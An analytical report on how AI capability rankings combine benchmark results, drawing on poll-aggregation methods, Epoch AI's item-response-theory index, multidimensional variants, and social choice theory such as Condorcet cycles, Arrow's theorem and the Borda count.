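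Split Ticket's comparison also does not fully isolate the effect of the partisan polls. Split Ticket compared FiveThirtyEight's weighted average of all polls with a plain mean of the nonpartisan ones, so some of the 2.4 points may come from the weighting.

*Are Republican pollsters “flooding the zone?”* (McKown-Dawson, 2024), published by Silver Bulletin, found that 2024 national polls from Republican-aligned firms had Harris ahead by 2.0 points, while those from other firms had her ahead by 3.4. The mean of all polls was 3.0, which implies that Republican-aligned firms supplied a little under 30% of them. Including a group of polls shifts a simple mean by the group's share multiplied by the gap between the groups, here 0.29 × 1.4, or 0.4 points.

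Weighting and adjustment should shrink that shift, and the October polls in Pennsylvania suggest that they did. The New Republic counted eleven polls from right-leaning firms or for right-leaning news outlets, in which Trump led by about 1 point, and seven from other pollsters, in which Harris led by about 1.7. A plain mean of all eighteen is practically a tie, so the right-leaning polls would have moved it more than 1.5 points toward Trump. Morris estimated that they moved FiveThirtyEight's average by 0.8, although the two calculations don't cover exactly the same polls.

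McKown-Dawson also compared five averages with different inclusion rules. VoteHub used only high-quality nonpartisan polls, Split Ticket left out Rasmussen and Trafalgar, and Silver Bulletin kept both. FiveThirtyEight used four firms that Silver Bulletin left out, including Quantus. The biggest gap between Silver Bulletin and any of the others, nationally or in a battleground state, was half a point. Split Ticket also recalculated its own 2024 averages with only high-quality nonpartisan polls, and Harris's position stayed the same or got worse in every race.

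A determined group could still exploit these methods. A cap on each firm's weight does not limit the combined weight of twenty new firms that publish two polls each, and a firm with two polls gets only a small house-effect adjustment. Silver Bulletin assumes a lean for polls with a partisan sponsor until the evidence overrides it, but this works only if the site knows who paid for the poll. Aggregators also disagree about the size of the lean. Silver Bulletin used about three points for presidential polls. In House polls, 538 (2024), as FiveThirtyEight then called itself, moved two points from the affiliated party to the other, which changes the margin by four.

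After the election, a task force of pollsters and academics, including Morris, assessed the polls for the American Association for Public Opinion Research. The task force calculated that 611 polls from the last two weeks of the campaign missed the final margin by 3.3 points on average, compared with 5.3 in 2020 (AAPOR, 2025). Republican-affiliated pollsters were slightly more accurate than the rest, but the task force warned against reading much into this. Polls overstated Democratic margins by 2.7 points that year, which would make any firm that always publishes Republican-friendly numbers look good. In 2022, when polls overstated Republicans by 0.6 points, the same habit would have made a firm look worse.

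The table fits that explanation. Leaving out the Republican-aligned polls improved the average in 2022 and worsened it in 2024, so an inclusion rule chosen because it worked best in one election would have been the wrong rule for the other.

### The case for medians

Sam Wang, a Princeton scientist, proposed avoiding most of these decisions by taking the median, the middle value when the polls are in order. The median requires no estimate of each firm's bias. According to Wang (2012), in *A nonpartisan statistical approach to Rasmussen data*, subtracting that bias raises three problems: someone must choose a neutral reference, some firms publish very few polls, and a firm may change its methods in the middle of a campaign.

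Wang's example has five polls in which candidate A leads by 2, 4, 0, 3 and 1 points. Both the mean and the median are 2. If the last poll shifts by five points, so that B leads by 4, the mean falls to 1 and A's estimated chance of winning drops from 98% to 74%. The median is still 2, and the chance estimated from it drops only to 90%. It drops at all because the polls are more spread out.

One outlier has little effect on a median, but many outliers on the same side can shift it substantially. In the Pennsylvania example, eleven of the nineteen October polls were right-leaning, so the median would have depended heavily on them.

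Using a median can also change which model leads an AI index. In the invented table of four benchmarks earlier in this report, model A led by one point because of its coding score. The median of the four differences (+8, +2, −3 and −4) is −0.5, so B would lead, and the size of A's coding lead would hardly matter. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the coding result is an error or a real strength.

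Wang also preferred to keep doubtful polls available. When HuffPost's polling database stopped listing landline-only polls in 2016, Wang's calculations, which relied on it, lost them too. Princeton Election Consortium's *What constitutes a good poll?* (2016) suggested listing every poll and leaving the doubtful ones out of the average by default, with a checkbox for users to add them back.

### Which parts of the comparison hold

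Silver's demand for one clear rule is easy to apply to AI indices. An index could commit in advance to dropping a benchmark when the top five models score within two points of each other, and to adding one only after it has been public for thirty days. Under the second rule, Artificial Analysis couldn't have added FrontierCode 2.0 to its index on the day the benchmark was released. Revising the index on fixed dates would also remove suspicion about timing, such as when a new version comes out one day after a major model's results.

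The rule would have to set conditions for including benchmarks instead of listing them by name. Cook Political Report's *About the relaunched 2024 Harris vs. Trump National Polling Average* (2024) names 21 polling organizations and counts only their polls. A fixed list is practical for one campaign, but a list of benchmarks would be out of date within months. The election-data company Decision Desk HQ has a better model. It accepts any poll that meets AAPOR's disclosure standards and comes with its methodology, dates and sample size. A benchmark's maker could likewise publish the harness, the test dates and the number of tasks without revealing private questions.

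Silver's argument about history also applies to AI rankings. If an editor recalculates last year's rankings using only the benchmarks that have since proved reliable, the index will seem to have identified strong models better than it did. The editor can prevent this by keeping each old version online with its date, and can still publish the recalculated series alongside them, as Gelman would allow.

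House-effect adjustment transfers much less well to AI rankings. All polls of a race estimate the same number, so a firm that is always three points off the others is probably making an error. Benchmarks measure different things. If a model always does better on office tasks than on physics, removing that difference would erase information a buyer wants. The polling method fits only when two testers run the same benchmark, as Surge AI and Artificial Analysis do with GDP.pdf. A steady gap between their scores would be a true house effect, which an analyst could estimate and subtract.

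### The missing election day

Elections show how far off each pollster was. They also reveal errors that all pollsters share, which comparing polls cannot detect. HuffPost's *Converting a Poll Average to a Forecast* (2012) explains that the site's average assumed house effects would cancel out across firms. If every firm leaned the same way, so would the average, and only past election results could indicate by how much. AAPOR's figures put that shared error at 3.1 points in 2016, 4.6 in 2020 and 2.7 in 2024, each time in the Democrats' favor.

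AI indices have no equivalent of an election result to check scores against, so their editors cannot rate benchmarks by past accuracy, as polling aggregators rate pollsters. If developers trained their models on material resembling most public benchmarks, the scores would all rise together, and an editor who compared the benchmarks with one another would find nothing odd.

Silver Bulletin offers a partial substitute. Its approval ratings have no election day either, so it chooses how quickly old polls lose weight by checking which setting best predicts new polls over the following two weeks. The editor of an index could do something similar by freezing the index on a certain date, waiting for people to write new tasks, and running the same model versions on them. For every pair of models, the editor would check whether the one with the higher index score also did better on the new tasks.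 The editor could then compare inclusion rules by the share of pairs that each orders correctly. This comparison should concentrate on pairs with close scores, since almost any rule orders the others correctly.

The choice of new tasks is the weak point, because an editor who picks them applies the same preferences to both the index and the check. Tasks that outsiders write on a fixed schedule would be safer. The AIME mathematics competition, for example, has new problems every year, though the 2025 set soon became too easy for leading models. Each company could also record how well models do its own new work in the months after an index appears. These records would be closer to an election result, but each would cover only one company's needs.

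New tasks can also share the flaws of old ones. A polling average can predict the next poll very well and still get the election wrong, because the next poll has the same bias. If the new tasks are short and easy to grade, like many existing benchmarks, a high share of correct pairs would be weak evidence of how models compare on long projects where nobody has written down the right answer.

Even election results don't settle which polls an average should include. AAPOR's task force found that most major choices of method had little relation to the size of a poll's error, and the verdict on partisan polls reversed between 2022 and 2024. An editor of an AI index would probably need several rounds of new tasks before one rule clearly did better than another. Until then, fixing a rule in advance can stop an editor from choosing benchmarks after seeing which model gains from them, but it can't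 make the rule neutral, because an editor who already knows that one company's models are strong at coding can still write a rule that gives coding a third of the weight.

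## The view that a statistical model should weigh every available result

If the weights come from the data, an editor can't set them to favor one company's strengths. Epoch AI takes this approach with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its staff gather the benchmark results they can find, and a statistical model uses them to estimate how capable each AI model is, how hard each benchmark is and how much each benchmark should count. Unlike Artificial Analysis, Epoch keeps tests that the leading models have mastered, because those tests still separate the weaker models that took them years earlier.

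### One formula for every benchmark

The method comes from item response theory, which test designers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b·(C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its index score. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope, α_b, determines how fast the score rises as capability passes difficulty. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because models fail most of them until they reach a certain level and then solve most of them. The curve has the same S shape as the Bradley–Terry formula behind Arena's ratings, with the benchmark in place of the opposing model.

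Take GPT-5, which has a capability of 150, and WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.08. The exponent is 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.368 with a minus sign, and 1 / (1 + e^−0.368) is 59%. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, is just as difficult but has a slope of 0.21, so GPT-5's expected score there is 72%. The same calculation for other capabilities gives this table:

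| Capability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 23% | 4% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 164 | 81.6% | 98.0% |
| 166 | 83.9% | 98.7% |

Capability has no natural scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two. (When the index launched, the second anchor was GPT-5 at medium effort.) Epoch calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, came out. At that rate, one point corresponds to a little under four weeks of progress.

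### Comparing models that took different tests

Epoch can also use the formula to estimate a model's capability from its score. A model that scores p on a benchmark has a capability of about D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α, so Epoch can compare two models that have no benchmark in common.

Suppose model X has taken only an older benchmark, P, and scored 60%. Model Y has taken only a newer one, Q, and scored 40%. A third model, Z, took both and scored 80% on P and 30% on Q. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, Z is 13.9 points above P's difficulty and 8.5 points below Q's, so Q is about 22 points harder than P. X is about four points above P's difficulty and Y is about four points below Q's, so Y leads X by about 14 points despite its lower score.

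In practice the slopes are unknown too, so the computer estimates everything at once from all the models that took more than one test. This also resolves an apparent circularity in the definitions, since a model is capable if it does well on hard benchmarks and a benchmark is hard if capable models do badly on it.

The comparison is only as reliable as the scores of the models that link the tests. If Z had scored 20% on Q instead of 30%, Y's lead over X would be almost 20 points, even though X's and Y's own scores would not have changed.

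Until recently, Epoch looked for the single set of values that best fitted the results. On 4 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry reported that Epoch had switched to a Bayesian model, which produces many plausible sets of values. Epoch publishes the average for each AI model and an interval that covers 90% of the plausible values.

### Weights that nobody sets

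No column of weights exists for the ECI, but some results still count more than others. Epoch estimates a noise level σ_b for each benchmark, which is the typical gap between actual and expected scores when the expected score is 50%. Dividing the noise by the steepness of the curve gives a rough margin of error for the capability that one result implies:

error in capability ≈ 2σ_b / (α_b·√(p(1 − p)))

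Suppose σ_b is 0.1 for both benchmarks in the table. For a model whose capability equals their difficulty, an ARC-AGI result has an error of 1.9 points and a WeirdML result an error of 5. Each result is weighted by one over its error squared, so ARC-AGI counts almost seven times as much. For a model with a capability of 166, the errors are 8.4 and 6.8, and WeirdML counts about one and a half times as much. The statistical model lowers ARC-AGI's weight automatically, and only for AI models too capable for the test to measure well, whereas an editor would have to notice that ARC-AGI was saturated and cut its weight.

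*A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simplified model of the same kind to work out how precisely a single result can place a model. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath would place a model at 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% would place it at 176, give or take 4.

Supporters also say that a statistical model can handle missing scores. A weighted sum needs a score for every model on every benchmark, so the editor has to run the missing tests, leave the model out or guess. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, used data covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Epoch AI notes that the method uses existing results and needs no votes or new test runs.

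Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* called the index "saturation-proof", which is true only while somebody keeps adding harder benchmarks. If every test in the pool were like ARC-AGI in the table, the index would barely distinguish a model at 164 from one at 166, and its intervals would widen.

### How the method did in tests

The paper's simplest check compared predicted scores with actual ones. The formula explained an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. An S-curve and a straight line cut off at 0 and 100% fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve matters little.

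The researchers also compared the index with time horizons, a measure from the evaluation group METR of how long people need for the software tasks that a model can complete. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data to compare was 62%. This is decent evidence that pooling results helps. Still, both measures rise with almost every new generation of models, so they would correlate highly even if the index often misordered models within a generation.

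The researchers also dropped a random part of the benchmarks 100 times and recalculated how fast the best models improve. The median was 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 with the full set, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. On the paper's scale, which differs from that of the published index, the jump from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is about 0.56 units. Changing the anchor or the minimum number of benchmarks per model made little difference, although a lower minimum produced more outliers.

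These results support using the index to measure the pace of progress. They give weaker support to its ranking of models, because changes that would swap the first two places can leave a trend over several years intact. The paper describes the fit as "sensitive to the specific set of included benchmarks".

The researchers also looked for signs of gaming by splitting recent benchmarks into those for which a leading developer had published a score, which developers might have targeted, and those for which none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group. Random splits often produced gaps as large, with p-values between 0.1 and 0.37, so the paper reports no significant evidence of gaming. But one group had only 9 benchmarks and the other 10, too few to rule out a modest effect. The ten best models in the paper were within about 0.2 units of one another, so a gap of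 0.12 would matter a good deal to their order if only some developers gained from it.

### The choices that remain

Someone still has to decide which benchmarks go into the pool. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, and adds older ones to cover a wider range of difficulty. Scores must run from 0 to 1, which excludes benchmarks that yield Elo ratings, such as WebDev Arena. Artificial Analysis had the same problem with AA-Briefcase and converted the ratings instead. The paper acknowledges that its pool probably leaned toward mathematics and reasoning, and suggests that users who disagree can pick their own benchmarks or weight some more heavily.

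Scores from the same statistical method may not be comparable if they draw on different pools of results. According to the profile *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch's method for internal use, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Few results connect these private tests with the public ones, so Anthropic's scores can't be compared with Epoch's.

Epoch also adjusts scores before fitting the model. For multiple-choice tests, it sets the score expected from random guessing to zero. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that Epoch also corrects for known errors in a benchmark. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers, so the highest possible score was 57%, and Epoch counts a score of 40% as 70%.

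#### Similar benchmarks count more than once

The fit treats each benchmark as separate evidence. In the paper's example, someone splits a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, and the fit then gives the same questions about double the weight. In a pool of ten equally weighted benchmarks, the split would raise those questions' share from 10% to about 18%. The intervals would also shrink, because the fit would treat the halves as independent measurements.

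This happens when several benchmarks cover similar ground. Epoch's pool has included FrontierMath's hardest tier as a separate benchmark from the other three tiers, as well as two tests of operating a computer, OSWorld and OSUniverse. Epoch avoids the most obvious duplication by counting only the newer score when a model has been tested on both versions of FrontierMath.

The paper proposes fitting the statistical model to answers to individual questions, as school examiners do, so that splitting a benchmark would not change the results. But many benchmarks publish only a total score, and a question-level index would have to leave those out.

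#### Results that are missing for a reason

The fit leaves out missing results, whether nobody ran the test or a developer ran it and withheld a disappointing score. Suppose a model scores 60%, 50% and 40% on three benchmarks, each with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. Its estimated capability is 150. If the developer publishes only the first two scores, the estimate rises to 152.

Hiding one result would matter far less with 20 results than with three. Epoch therefore requires a model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%. If a model meets this condition, Epoch keeps all its scores, including those near 0% or 100%.

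Epoch accepts that developers may publish only flattering results. It replies that it runs some benchmarks itself and collects others from independent leaderboards, and that these results appear whether or not they are good. This is a fair answer for well-known models, but a weaker one for a model that has barely reached the minimum and whose scores come mostly from its developer. The paper listed only five benchmarks that Epoch ran itself.

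Epoch concedes that its index will overestimate models whose developers optimize for particular benchmarks. It adds that developers of open-weight models seem to do this more aggressively, so the gap between open and closed models may be larger than it appears in the index.

#### One score for all settings

Epoch used to give each effort setting its own index score. It now takes a model's highest result on each benchmark, whatever the effort setting or the company running the model, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. Mordi, who reported the change in early 2026 in *Epoch AI Updates Capability Index with Stronger Benchmarking Method*, wrote that Epoch also made it because models tested in several configurations had appeared several times, which made comparisons messy.

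An earlier Epoch AI table listed GPT-5 mini at 142 on medium effort, and a later one has a single entry for the model, at 146. The new rule may explain the difference, but Epoch also adds results and recalculates the index, which could change the score too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, and another Epoch table lists it at 153.1.

The new rule makes the table easier to read, but a score may now combine a model's maximum-effort result on one benchmark with its medium-effort result on another, a combination no customer can buy. Taking the best of several results also tends to favor models with more attempts.

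### First overall, behind in software

Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The first two use subsets of the benchmarks in the general index, while the cybersecurity index also includes benchmarks from outside it. To get a score for a field, a model needs results between 5% and 95% on at least two of its benchmarks. All the indices share a scale, so a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model scoring 160 overall, but less well on the others.

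OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first on the general index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on the software benchmarks. (Both scored 53 on the Intelligence Index in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*.) If a buyer takes a weighted average of the general and software scores, Fable 5.1 moves ahead once software has more than 40% of the weight. At 40%, its 3-point lead on software offsets Astra's 2-point lead on the general index, since 0.4 × 3 equals 0.6 × 2.

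The general index had no such percentage, but its mix of benchmarks had the same effect. If Epoch's pool had contained many more software benchmarks of the kind Fable 5.1 did well on, the two models would have scored closer together or ranked in the opposite order.

The two-point lead was also small compared with the uncertainty. In Epoch's data from the summer of 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with a score of 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were within 1.5 points of it, and their intervals were almost as wide.

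Overlapping intervals don't mean that two models are equal, and the Bayesian version offers a better way to compare them. A standard fit produces 4,000 plausible sets of scores, and the share in which one model is ahead estimates the probability that it really is ahead. That probability accounts for noise in the results, but not for the fact that Epoch could reasonably have chosen a different pool.

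In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested the successors of both models and four others on tasks from its own staff's work. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two at the top of the ECI. The index ranks models against one another, so a high rank doesn't mean that a model can do a particular employer's work.

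### "Claudiness"

If capability were one quantity, every pool of benchmarks would measure the same thing, and changing the pool would only make the estimates more or less precise. The case for the index therefore depends on how close benchmark results come to having a single dimension.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tested this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first sum accounted for about half of the variation. It gave similar positive weights to science questions, coding tests, games and mathematics, so models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others.

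The second sum was much smaller and only borderline significant compared with random data. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights to video, visual physics and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The essay named it "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 at the bottom.

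The paper found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which asks where a photo was taken. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The order of Astra and Fable 5.1 similarly depended on how much weight software received.

Many scores were missing, and Epoch estimated them from the scores of the five most similar models, which may have made models from one company look more alike than they are. The data also predate the models of 2026.

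The essay focuses more on why one dimension explains so much. A single underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or the abilities may be separate and developers may work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases, but the second would be worse for the index, because the pattern would break if a developer stopped investing in one skill. The essay treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the second explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models were unexceptional at advanced mathematics.

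### Four scores instead of one

In September 2026, researchers outside Epoch published a version of the index with four dimensions so that it could include human test-takers. A single scale couldn't represent both people and models, because most people solve nearly all ARC-AGI puzzles but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

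In the new version each test-taker has four abilities, and each benchmark has four loadings, which are numbers for how much each ability matters on that benchmark. The expected score depends on the weighted sum of the abilities, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The researchers named the abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most:

- fluid intelligence, from abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI
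- scientific knowledge and reasoning
- agentic capabilities, from long tasks such as software changes
- "legacy QA", from older question-answering tests

This version predicted scores held back from the fit far better than a single scale did, which is the best evidence so far that one number leaves out real information. It was also much harder to fit. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated runs of the same program produced different sets of abilities.

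The researchers got the runs to agree on the four abilities only by assuming that an expert is at least as good as a generalist on every ability and that a new model in a family is probably better than the last one. The second assumption is risky for a ranking because it gives a new release a small advantage before the results are in. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently from the other six.

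The sparse data was the biggest problem for the fourth ability, legacy QA. Few developers run old question-answering tests on new models, so the leading models had no results on the eight benchmarks that define this ability most purely. Their legacy QA scores came mainly from the assumption about families, and the researchers left the ability out of their forecasts.

A reader who wants a single ranking from the four scores must also decide how much each ability counts, because one model may lead on agentic work and another on science.

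## The view that benchmark results should be counted like ballots

Anyone who combines models' scores for agentic work and science into one ranking has to decide how many points of one are worth a point of the other. Some researchers avoid that decision by using only the order in which each benchmark ranks the models. They treat the models as candidates and each benchmark as a voter whose ballot lists them from best to worst, then combine the ballots with rules from social choice theory, the mathematics of combining rankings.

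Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, call a ranking cardinal if it uses the scores and ordinal if it uses only the order of the models on each benchmark. The indices of Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI are cardinal. HELM, a Stanford project that tests language models on many tasks, began as an ordinal ranking. Counting results like ballots, as ordinal rankings do, is attractive when results come in different units, such as accuracy in percent and speed in seconds, because the units don't have to be converted. It also stops a huge lead on one test from outweighing everything else.

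### When majorities go in a circle

The simplest ballot rule compares the models two at a time and ranks A above B if A does better on more benchmarks. Take three invented models and three benchmarks:

| Benchmark (invented) | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A | B | C |
| Science | B | C | A |
| Office work | C | A | B |

A beats B on coding and office work, and B beats C on coding and science. But C beats A on science and office work, so whichever model the editor puts first, another model beats it on two of the three benchmarks. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785, and social choice theorists call it a Condorcet cycle.

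In a cycle, an editor can put any of the three models first by leaving out one benchmark. Without office work, B beats C on both remaining benchmarks and A ties with both B and C, so B comes first. Dropping coding instead puts C first, and dropping science puts A first.

Real results contain cycles too. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) used HELM's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and treated different measurements of the same test as the voters. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. The researchers searched each subject for three models and three measurements that formed a cycle, and found at least one in 51 of the 57. Because they were looking for cycles, this shows that cycles are easy to find, but not that most comparisons contain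 one.

### Arrow's theorem

Majority rule is only one way to combine ballots, so another rule might do better. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can meet five conditions that each sound modest. Applied to benchmarks, they are:

- **Any ballots.** The rule must work whatever orders the benchmarks produce.
- **A consistent order.** The result must be a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
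- **Unanimity.** If A beats B on every benchmark, A must rank above B.
- **No dictator.** No benchmark may decide the order of every pair of models regardless of the other benchmarks.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The order of A and B must depend only on which of the two does better on each benchmark, not on where other models finish.

Arrow's theorem holds whenever there are at least three models to rank. For any rule based on ballots alone, some possible set of results will make the rule break one of the theorem's conditions, though not every set does. The designer can choose only which condition to give up. Majority rule gives up the consistent order, while the rules that leaderboards have used give up independence.

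### How a third model can decide first place

The best-known of those rules is the Borda count. On each benchmark, a model gets one point for every model it beats. With three models, first place gets 2 points, second gets 1 and third gets 0. HELM originally ranked models by mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats, averaged across benchmarks. This gives the same order as the Borda count if there are no ties. MTEB, a leaderboard for models that turn text into numbers for uses such as search, uses the Borda count directly.

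Suppose that on three of five benchmarks the order is A, B, C, and on the other two it is B, C, A.

| Model | Points from the three A, B, C benchmarks | Points from the two B, C, A benchmarks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 |
| C | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

B wins by 7 points to 6. If the editor removes C, which was last by a wide margin, only two models remain and first place is worth one point, so A beats B by 3 to 2. The editor's choice of which models to list has decided which one comes first, even though no benchmark score has changed.

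A can also overtake B while C stays on the list. Suppose C improves and overtakes B on the three benchmarks that A wins, so that their order becomes A, C, B. A still has 6 points, but B drops to 4 and A takes first place, although A and B finish in the same order on every benchmark as before. Arrow's independence condition covers exactly this kind of change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), the condition compares two sets of ballots over the same list, so removing a candidate is a slightly different matter, though Arrow confused the two in his own example of a candidate who dies. Zhang and Hardt state the condition for lists of models that can differ, which fits a leaderboard better because models join and leave all the time.

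In the example, C finishes directly behind B on all five benchmarks, as a smaller version of B might. B's developer could therefore gain first place by releasing C. If the developer also released a model that finished directly behind C, B would lead A by 12 points to 9. Social choice theorists call near-identical candidates clones. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) gives cases in which standard methods for training models on human preferences are also vulnerable to near-duplicate answers.

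*Beyond Arrow* includes a real example in which adding a model changed the order of the others. The researchers ranked 15 models on a world history exam by their average place for accuracy, speed and answer length, and Claude 3 Opus came third. They then added Llama 2, which was the least accurate and finished last, but was faster than Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus dropped a place on speed and fell to fifth overall, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, which were both faster than Llama 2. The researchers found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

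Some people don't think a ranking should be independent in Arrow's sense. Gerry Mackie, whose objection is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, used the example of the 2000 US presidential election. Voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln were irrelevant to the choice between Al Gore and George W. Bush, but their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot, arguably weren't. Similarly, other models can help in comparing models A and B. If A finishes one place ahead of B on three benchmarks and two places behind on the other two, the model between them on those two is some evidence that A's losses were larger than its wins. The Borda count uses the other models to measure these gaps. But where those models fall depends on what developers happened to release, so a three-point gap in scores can span ten places in a crowded part of the ranking and one place elsewhere.

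### Why a plain average escapes

A model's average score depends only on its own results, so adding or removing other models can't reverse the order of two models. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply, because averages use the scores themselves and not just the order of models on each benchmark. *Joint aggregation of cardinal and ordinal evaluations* (Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno, 2021) reports that Ralph Keeney proved in 1976 that averaging ratings satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, but adds that averaging implicitly requires all judges to use the same scale.

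Judges often use the same scoring scale differently. Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno studied a student paper competition in which 63 judges scored 58 papers, with written instructions on what each score meant. Four judges gave one paper's contribution to its field a 7 or 8 out of 10, meaning that journals should publish it, while the fifth gave it a 2, meaning that they should reject it. Each judge read only three to five papers, so a paper's average depended heavily on which judges it got.

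Benchmarks usually test all the models, so if a strict benchmark lowers every score by 20 points, the order of the averages stays the same. The spread of the scores matters more. If models score close together on a benchmark, as they do on a saturated one, it has little effect on that order. An average also counts a point on one benchmark the same as a point on another, although points may be much easier to gain on one of them.

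Zhang and Hardt tested this by putting random answers in the answer keys of some tasks. This narrows the gaps between models' scores on those tasks without changing which model should do better. If the keys to half the questions are random, every expected gap halves, which has much the same effect as halving the task's weight. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks openly available models by average score, these changes reordered the top models. Across seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmark suites, they found that the more a suite's tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the more such irrelevant changes could alter the overall ranking. An editor could get a perfectly stable ranking by using one task many times, but it would measure performance on only that task.

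Repeating a task can change the ranking in a mixed suite rather than stabilise it. In an example from *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), three systems average 86, 85 and 84 over three tasks. Adding a near-copy of the third task changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88, which reverses the order. If each system instead gets one Borda point for every system it beats on a task, the totals go from 4, 3 and 2 to a three-way tie at 4. The copy still affects the result, but it adds at most two points per system, however wide the gaps in the scores are.

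### How the problem returns

A ranking by average score is guaranteed to keep two models in the same order, whichever other models are listed, only if those two models' scores also stay the same. Min–max normalisation doesn't meet this condition, because on each benchmark it gives the weakest model listed 0 and the strongest 1. In the next table, A has a higher plain average than B. C and D are both weaker than A and B on both benchmarks, and the editor lists only one of them.

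| Model (invented) | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Plain average | Normalised average if C is listed | Normalised average if D is listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 65 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| B | 70 | 56 | 63 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| C | 30 | 44 | 37 | 0 | – |
| D | 60 | 20 | 40 | – | 0 |

If C is on the list, B comes first, because C's very low score on benchmark 1 makes A's ten-point lead there look small. If D is on the list instead, A comes first. The order of A and B therefore depends on a third model that nobody would buy. An editor can avoid this by fixing the ends of the scale in advance, as Artificial Analysis does when it converts the ratings from AA-Briefcase.

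Even with that fixed formula, other models can affect the ratings themselves, since ratings come from pairwise comparisons. Suppose testers collect 100 votes on each pair of three models. A beats B by 52 to 48 and C by 60 to 40, while B beats C by 70 to 30. If only A and B are listed, a Bradley–Terry fit puts A 14 points ahead. If C is added, B has 118 wins to A's 112, and the same method puts B 14 points ahead. So if even one benchmark in a long list uses ratings, the overall ranking can depend on which models are listed, unless the publisher keeps old ratings fixed when new models arrive.

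### Ratios and the geometric mean

Another way to put different benchmarks on one scale is to divide each score by a reference model's score on the same benchmark. Computer engineers compared machines this way for decades. In *How not to lie with statistics* (1986), Fleming and Wallace argued that taking the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions. For example, model X might score 2 and 5 on two tests where a higher score is better, while model Y scores 4 and 2.

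| Reference | Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's scores | X | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X's scores | Y | 2 | 0.4 | 1.20 | 0.89 |
| Y's scores | X | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.50 | 1.12 |
| Y's scores | Y | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

By the arithmetic mean, Y is 20% better when X is the reference, and X is 50% better when Y is the reference, so the reference model loses both times. The arithmetic mean gives a large ratio more influence than an equally extreme small one, since twice as good counts as +1 and half as good as −0.5.

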